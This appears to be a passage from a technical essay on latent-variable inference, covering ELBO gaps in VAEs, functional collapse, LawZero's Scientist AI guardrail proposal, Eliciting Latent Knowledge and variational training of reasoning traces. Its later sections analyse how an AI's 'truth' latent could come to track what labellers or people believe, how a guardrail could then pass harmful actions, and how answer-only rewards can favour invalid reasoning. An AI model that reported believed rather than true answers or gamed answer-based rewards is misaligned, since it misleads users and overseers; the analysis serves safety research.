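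The objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, because its penalty is calculated for a wider distribution than the one sampled during training. In the example above, this makes the penalty too small by 0.60 nats per latent. The reported improvement in fit on MNIST, from 97.2 to 78.4 nats, is therefore hard to interpret. At the strongest setting, the formula gives the decoder's noise a variance of about 0.01, while Demisse reports that σ settles near 0.4. The penalty would then be too small by about 1.3 nats per latent, or 39 nats in total. If the reported scores use the same penalty as training, this error is larger than the whole improvement. Demisse avoids importance-weighted estimates because they can overstate the loss when the noise is very small. But for the same sampling distribution, a valid ELBO cannot give a better score than the importance-weighted bound.

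A latent can be informative and still be wrong, as the rotated latents in the two-cause example were. Demisse acknowledges that a model with more latents than the data require will naturally leave some unused, so an empty latent can be right, and having 30 out of 30 latents in use is not necessarily a success.

### Partial labels for the latents

Labels can give a latent a meaning that the observations alone cannot. A semi-supervised VAE divides its latents into a label y, known for some of the data, and an unobserved remainder z. Its objective combines a bound on log p(x) for unlabelled data, a bound on log p(x,y) for labelled data, and a reward for predicting the known labels. People use these models to generate examples with a chosen label, or to estimate how a given patient would have looked with a different label. Both uses require an accurate p(x|y).

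Yacoby and colleagues found that training can produce a decoder that computes the same function of z for every label y, which makes p(x|y) the same for all labels. They call this *functional collapse*. They demonstrated it with two equally common groups of points on a semicircle. Both groups cover the whole arc, but the median angle is 127 degrees in the first and 22.5 degrees in the second.

A point at 90 degrees could belong to either group. Its z would be about −0.67 in the first group and 0.82 in the second, so without a label its posterior has two peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. If the decoder treats the groups identically, each point has only one plausible z, and the overall distribution of points can still be exactly right.

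We can estimate when collapse raises the objective by comparing the true model with a fully collapsed one. If the noise is small, collapse removes a gap of about 0.25 nats for each unlabelled point. It also lowers the objective by about 0.25 nats for each labelled point, because the model can no longer use the label to predict the position. With equal weights and no reward for predicting labels, the collapsed model therefore has the higher objective once unlabelled points outnumber labelled ones, which is the situation semi-supervised methods are designed for.

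Importance weighting prevented the collapse, but extra encoder steps did not. With importance weighting, the model overfitted its few labels, and its decoder jumped abruptly from one side of the semicircle to the other. The Gaussian q had made the decoder ignore the labels, but it had also kept the decoder smooth. The importance-weighted model learned p(x|y) much better than the ordinary VAE and p(x) much worse. On a test of how far samples from p(x) differed from the data, it scored 0.694 and the ordinary VAE scored 0.196.

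With a continuous label, importance weighting improved p(x) but not p(x|y). The reward for predicting labels also caused a problem, because the encoder predicted a single Gaussian while the correct distribution of y given x had two peaks. Increasing the reward improved the predictions but made the groups more alike.

Yacoby and colleagues report a similar pattern on three real datasets with 10% of the labels available, but their results are mixed. On Titanic passenger records, importance weighting worsened p(x) and somewhat improved p(x|y), as on the semicircle. On records of diabetic eye disease, it improved both. On a survey of contraceptive choice, it improved p(x) but worsened p(x|y) for all three groups.

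One proposal is to check for the risk of functional collapse in advance by training a simple classifier to predict y from x. If the classifier performs poorly, the groups probably overlap in the way that leads to collapse. The proposal also includes a flexible q for the unlabelled data and a penalty on the decoder's weights to limit overfitting.

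## When the latent variable is the truth of a statement

A language model's training text shows what people wrote, but rarely whether it was true. If developers want a system to report the truth instead of what people tend to say, they have to treat the truth of each statement as a latent variable. Even if the system predicted text well and inferred its latent variables exactly, the variable labelled "true" could stand for something else, such as what most authors believe. Users would be unlikely to notice, because they need such a system most for claims they can't check themselves.

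LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing a system of this kind called Scientist AI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

### Facts about who said what

If the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on it would learn to repeat the claim, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI*. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a particular source made the claim at a particular time. That record is true even though the claim is false, so many such records would mainly teach the system about the people who make the claim.

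LawZero calls this rewriting *contextualization*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results keep a factual syntax ("X is true"). Everything else becomes a *communication act* ("author A wrote X"), which leaves the truth of X as a latent variable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the central component of its proposed system, the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns a probability that the statement is true. Whenever a record shows someone asserting X, "X is true" must be among the latent variables that could explain the record. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other latent statements that might help explain it, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to all of them. Users could then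 ask the Predictor directly whether X is true, even in fields where the data contain only communication acts.

The target for the Predictor's answer about a statement y in context x is a Bayesian posterior:

P₀(y | x, D)

Here D is the dataset and P₀ is a prior over causal models. A causal model is a program that specifies how each variable depends on others, including how sources come to assert things. The prior might, for example, favour shorter programs.

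LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using the system as a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' actions when those actions seem likely to cause harm. If the latent variable has the wrong value, the guardrail could let a harmful action through.

### What the convergence results cover

Bengio and colleagues call a statement observable if someone could observe it directly or deduce it from such observations. Other statements, such as those about a person's intentions, are unobservable. Their accuracy results give different guarantees for the two kinds of statement.

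| | Observable statements that the data settle | Latent statements that the data leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The output of a program | Whether an author meant to deceive |
| What the Predictor approaches | The true/false/unknown verdicts of the posterior with unlimited data | The posterior probability, within a margin |
| Support | A proposition with a short proof | A claim with an informal argument |

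The method for latent statements uses the fact that "the posterior probability of X is between 0.7 and 0.8" is either true or false, given the prior and the data, even if nobody can ever check X. If the Predictor returns 0.75 and is within 0.02 of the posterior probability, that probability lies between 0.73 and 0.77.

This guarantees that inference is accurate, but not that the inferred value of the latent variable is correct, because the posterior itself can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and give three possible reasons: a bad prior, too little data, or a model class that excludes the truth.

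They also assume the convergence itself, meaning that the share of deployment queries on which the Predictor differs noticeably from the posterior shrinks to zero as training continues. Their result about confident errors then follows almost immediately. If the Predictor returns more than 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, the two differ by more than 0.05. The assumption makes such queries rare, but unusual queries could still produce confident errors.

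Another condition is that the data eventually supply all the information that observable variables hold about the causal model. Meeting this condition doesn't help when two causal models predict the same observations but differ about a latent variable, as in the earlier example of a single source that asserts 60% of claims. In that case, only the prior can favour one model over the other. If the prior were symmetric between truth and falsehood, the probability that an asserted claim is true would be exactly 0.5, however many assertions the data contained. That answer is uninformative, but it's better than choosing one of the models and reporting 0.75 or 0.30. A prior that gives more weight to sources favouring true claims would produce a more useful answer, but that answer would depend on the prior being right.

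Two further assumptions connect the latent variable to its intended meaning. The first is that factual variables will be central to the best explanations of the data. If a compound has some property, that one fact can explain assertions in many contexts, whereas a model without it would have to explain each context separately. The second is that, with enough data, the Predictor will interpret the statements as people intend. The same words express the claim in "X is true" and "author A wrote X", so Bengio and colleagues expect the simplest interpretation to give them the same meaning in both.

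However, a shared belief can also explain many assertions at once, as the press releases did in the earlier example. Measurements, or sources that don't share the belief, could separate it from the truth. Bengio and colleagues describe both assumptions as premises to test. They suggest checking whether answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and whether the Predictor distinguishes factual statements from reports of what someone said.

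### A fixed target and a learned one

The prior and the dataset stay fixed throughout training. The reliability of each source is uncertain, but training can't set it freely, because it is part of the causal models, and the prior and the data determine the posterior over those models. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the Predictor equals this posterior and positive otherwise. A weak Predictor therefore can't improve its score by changing the model of the sources, only by moving closer to the posterior.

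This rules out the effect described in the earlier sections if the objective meets the requirement. The paper states what the objective must achieve but doesn't construct one or say that it would be an ELBO. The posterior takes too much compute to calculate, so a working system would need a substitute that it can calculate.

The choice of substitute matters because the Predictor supplies every probability in an explanation. It estimates how likely a claim is to be true, how likely a source is to assert the claim if it is true, and how likely the claim is to be true once the source has asserted it. The objective has to hold the Predictor to the fixed prior as well as remove inconsistencies, which is how Bengio and colleagues describe training. The prior is needed because all the competing models of the single source give estimates that are consistent with one another and agree with the observed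 text.

One proposed structure uses one part of the objective to fit beliefs about the past to the dataset and another to extend those beliefs to the future. Gradients from the second part can't change the beliefs about the past. This would stop forecasts from distorting explanations, but it doesn't determine how the first part would enforce the prior.

### An encoder that cannot judge claims

Suppose developers train a model of the source and an encoder together by maximising an ELBO. The source still asserts 60% of claims, but the encoder can't distinguish true claims from false ones and gives every claim the same probability of being true.

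Take the first model from the single-source example, whose posterior is 0.75 for asserted claims and 0.125 for the rest. The best single answer is about 0.47, which leaves an average gap of

0.6 × KL(0.47 ‖ 0.75) + 0.4 × KL(0.47 ‖ 0.125) ≈ 0.25 nats

In another model, the source asserts 60% of claims whether or not they are true. This is posterior collapse. The source's assertions give no evidence about truth, so inference that gives the same answer whether or not a claim is asserted is exactly right under this model.

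| | Informative source | Uninformative source |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion rate if true | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Assertion rate if false | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Predicted assertion rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Log-likelihood (nats) | −0.673 | −0.673 |
| Inference gap (nats) | 0.250 | 0 |
| ELBO (nats) | −0.923 | −0.673 |

Both models fit the data equally well, but the bound is higher for the uninformative one. A single exact update of the model reaches it. Because the encoder gives the same output for every claim, the update counts 60% of true claims and 60% of false claims as asserted, so it sets both rates to 0.6. The system then treats the source as uninformative, although the fault was in the encoder. The prior can settle at any value, because a system that gives every claim a 2% chance of being true has the same bound as one that gives every claim a 98% chance.

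More sources would not prevent this. With three independent sources like the informative one, maximum likelihood could recover the correct model, up to swapped labels. But with a constant encoder, the gap at the correct model is 0.92 nats per claim, while treating all three sources as uninformative lowers the fit by only 0.18 nats. The bound is therefore 0.74 nats higher for the wrong model.

A less extreme encoder has a subtler effect. Suppose there is one source, and the encoder gives claims it asserts a 0.6 probability of being true and other claims 0.4. The best model then has a prior of 0.52 and assertion rates of 0.69 for true claims and 0.50 for false ones. It fits the data perfectly and has no gap between the encoder and the model's posterior, but its estimate of the source's reliability comes from the encoder's limitations.

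If the informative model were a fixed target, as the posterior is for Scientist AI, the constant encoder would stay 0.25 nats away from it. Anyone who could measure the error would still find it, and only better inference would reduce it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The latent variable can also have the wrong meaning when inference is exact. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, discusses the related problem of how to make a model's answers reflect what it has learned about the world when people can't check those answers.

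Suppose people label the claims they can check, and developers train a system to match the labels. The system could learn to report whether each claim is true or to predict what the labeller would say. These strategies give the same answers wherever the labellers are right. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a system that predicts the labellers perfectly has no loss, while one that reports the truth and allows for a 5% error rate has a loss of about 0.20 nats per label. Training then favours predicting the labellers, and the resulting system would give the wrong answer on any claim that people misjudge.

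Better inference would not solve this, because inference can be exact under both strategies, each for its own latent variable. The problem is that the labels don't single out the truth and may fit something else better.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, proposes a way round the problem that has two parts. First, Scientist AI's latents have names in ordinary language, so the system can generalise from statements it has seen to statements about things nobody observed. Second, a classifier trained only on statements whose truth is certain can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It might answer "unknown" about something it could have deduced, but with enough data and computation its confident answers should be right. Bengio concludes that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. He considers this sufficient for safety because a guardrail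 can refuse any action that the system isn't confident is safe.

The argument is strongest for statements that the system can deduce. For uncertain statements, such as predictions of future harm, Bengio applies it to statements about their posterior probability. The system could then confidently and correctly report that the posterior probability of harm is below 1%, even though the posterior is wrong about the harm.

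The meaning of the latents might also drift. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift and said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the latents mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. Such a test should catch a latent with a strange meaning, but it might miss one that tracks what people believe instead of what is true, since the two agree on most claims.

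Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network might contain beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements. They answer that their safety argument doesn't need to exclude this, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training gives no reward for coordinating them. They give the example of a chatbot guardrail that would have to make 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 10^−20,000. They stress that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

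A misunderstood latent variable would cause errors that are far from independent. If "this reply is safe" came to mean "people would think this reply is safe", thousands of judgements could be wrong for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that a misreading would coincide with a particular harm only by accident, and that it would probably conflict with paraphrases and other related statements. This is plausible for an arbitrary misreading but less convincing for this one, because people's beliefs about safety are fairly consistent and are most likely to be wrong where the danger is hard to see.

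### Reasoning text as a latent variable

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, treat this text, called a reasoning trace, as the latent variable. For a question x and a trace z, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct | x) = Σ p(z|x) P(correct | x, z)

where the sum covers every trace the model might write. Nobody can compute this sum, so they train a second language model, q, to propose traces. It sees the question and a hint containing a correct answer. The ELBO here is a bound on log P(correct | x), and the model posterior is the reasoning model's own distribution of traces, reweighted by how often each leads to a correct answer.

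Unlike Scientist AI's target, this posterior can change during training, because training changes how the model reasons and how it gets from a trace to an answer. Training also changes which traces q proposes.

Suppose a model is asked to simplify 16/64. In 60% of its traces, it divides top and bottom by 16. In another 10%, it crosses out the two sixes, which is invalid but also gives 1/4. The remaining 30% end in a wrong answer. Both the valid and invalid methods always give the correct answer, so the posterior keeps their 6:1 ratio and gives them probabilities of 86% and 14%.

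Suppose that q, having seen the answer, proposes crossing out the sixes 70% of the time and the valid method 30% of the time. The gap is then 0.80 nats, and the reasoning model can close it by using the invalid method in 49% of its traces and the valid one in 21%. It still answers correctly 70% of the time, so the likelihood is unchanged, but the bound rises by 0.80 nats and the reasoning gets worse. Training on questions about other fractions would discourage this particular mistake, but training would do much less to discourage an invalid step that rarely affects the answer.

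Zhou and colleagues train q with the reversed KL divergence, as reweighted wake-sleep does, to avoid a similar shortcut, in which q would copy the answer from the hint into the trace. The reasoning model writes traces without a hint, and q learns to imitate each trace in proportion to how often it leads to a correct answer. This should also make q less likely to favour invalid methods that the reasoning model seldom uses.

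They first trained a reasoning model on 16,710 maths and coding problems with traces from stronger models, then q, and then the final model. In the main experiments, the final model learned from the original trace for each problem and the highest-weighted of eight traces from q. The method allows repeated rounds, but they ran only one, so q never adapted to the final model. This limited how far the two could drift together.

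The weights should correct for traces that q favours more than the reasoning model does. But the ratio p(z|x)/q(z|x,hint) is very noisy for traces of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the per-token ratios instead. If that mean is 0.99 over 1,000 tokens, the full ratio is about 0.00004. Using 0.99 in its place corrects for q's preferences much less than an exact importance-weighted bound would.

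The final models gave more correct answers. The table shows average accuracy for versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight language model. The other tests cover coding, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Maths tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Original traces only | 51.4% | 40.4% |
| Variational method | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| Variational method, traces proposed without the answer hint | 48.2% | 37.8% |

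The answer hint helped produce useful training traces. But these tests score only final answers and working code, so they don't show whether the reasoning was valid. A higher score could come from better reasoning, or from traces that contain errors but still help the model reach the answer.

The same uncertainty applies to ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Zhou and colleagues show that this training pushes the model's traces towards the same posterior, with more weight on questions the model already answers well. The model has no separate q to adapt to, but the posterior still doesn't penalise an invalid trace if it leads to the correct answer as reliably as a valid one does.

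Later work changes what the latent variable is and when inference happens. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that if q sees the answer during training, its traces may differ from those the model must later write from the question alone. The model then gets too little training on some of the kinds of traces it would write itself.

*ReGuLaR* (2026) replaces written reasoning with a sequence of internal states. One part of a language model, the encoder, produces the states, and another part, the decoder, turns them into text, so joint training can adapt each part to the other. The decoder has to predict an existing written explanation from the states, which ties the states to that explanation, including any errors in it.

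*Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) improves inference while the model answers a question. The method alternates between writing a trace and adjusting a vector that guides the trace, which the paper interprets as raising an ELBO. If the model's parameters stay fixed, any rise in the bound comes from better inference. But the bound is on the probability the model assigns to the question, so raising it makes the trace more probable under the model without checking whether the mathematics is correct.

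Scientist AI's Explainer would produce something closer to a checkable argument, because the Predictor assigns a probability to each statement in it. However, these checks aren't independent, because a Predictor that misinterprets a latent could assign high probabilities to both a faulty step and its conclusion.

A direct test would have people or a proof checker mark each reasoning step in traces with correct answers, sampled before and after training. If answer accuracy rose while the share of valid traces fell, training would have made the reasoning more useful for getting answers but less correct.
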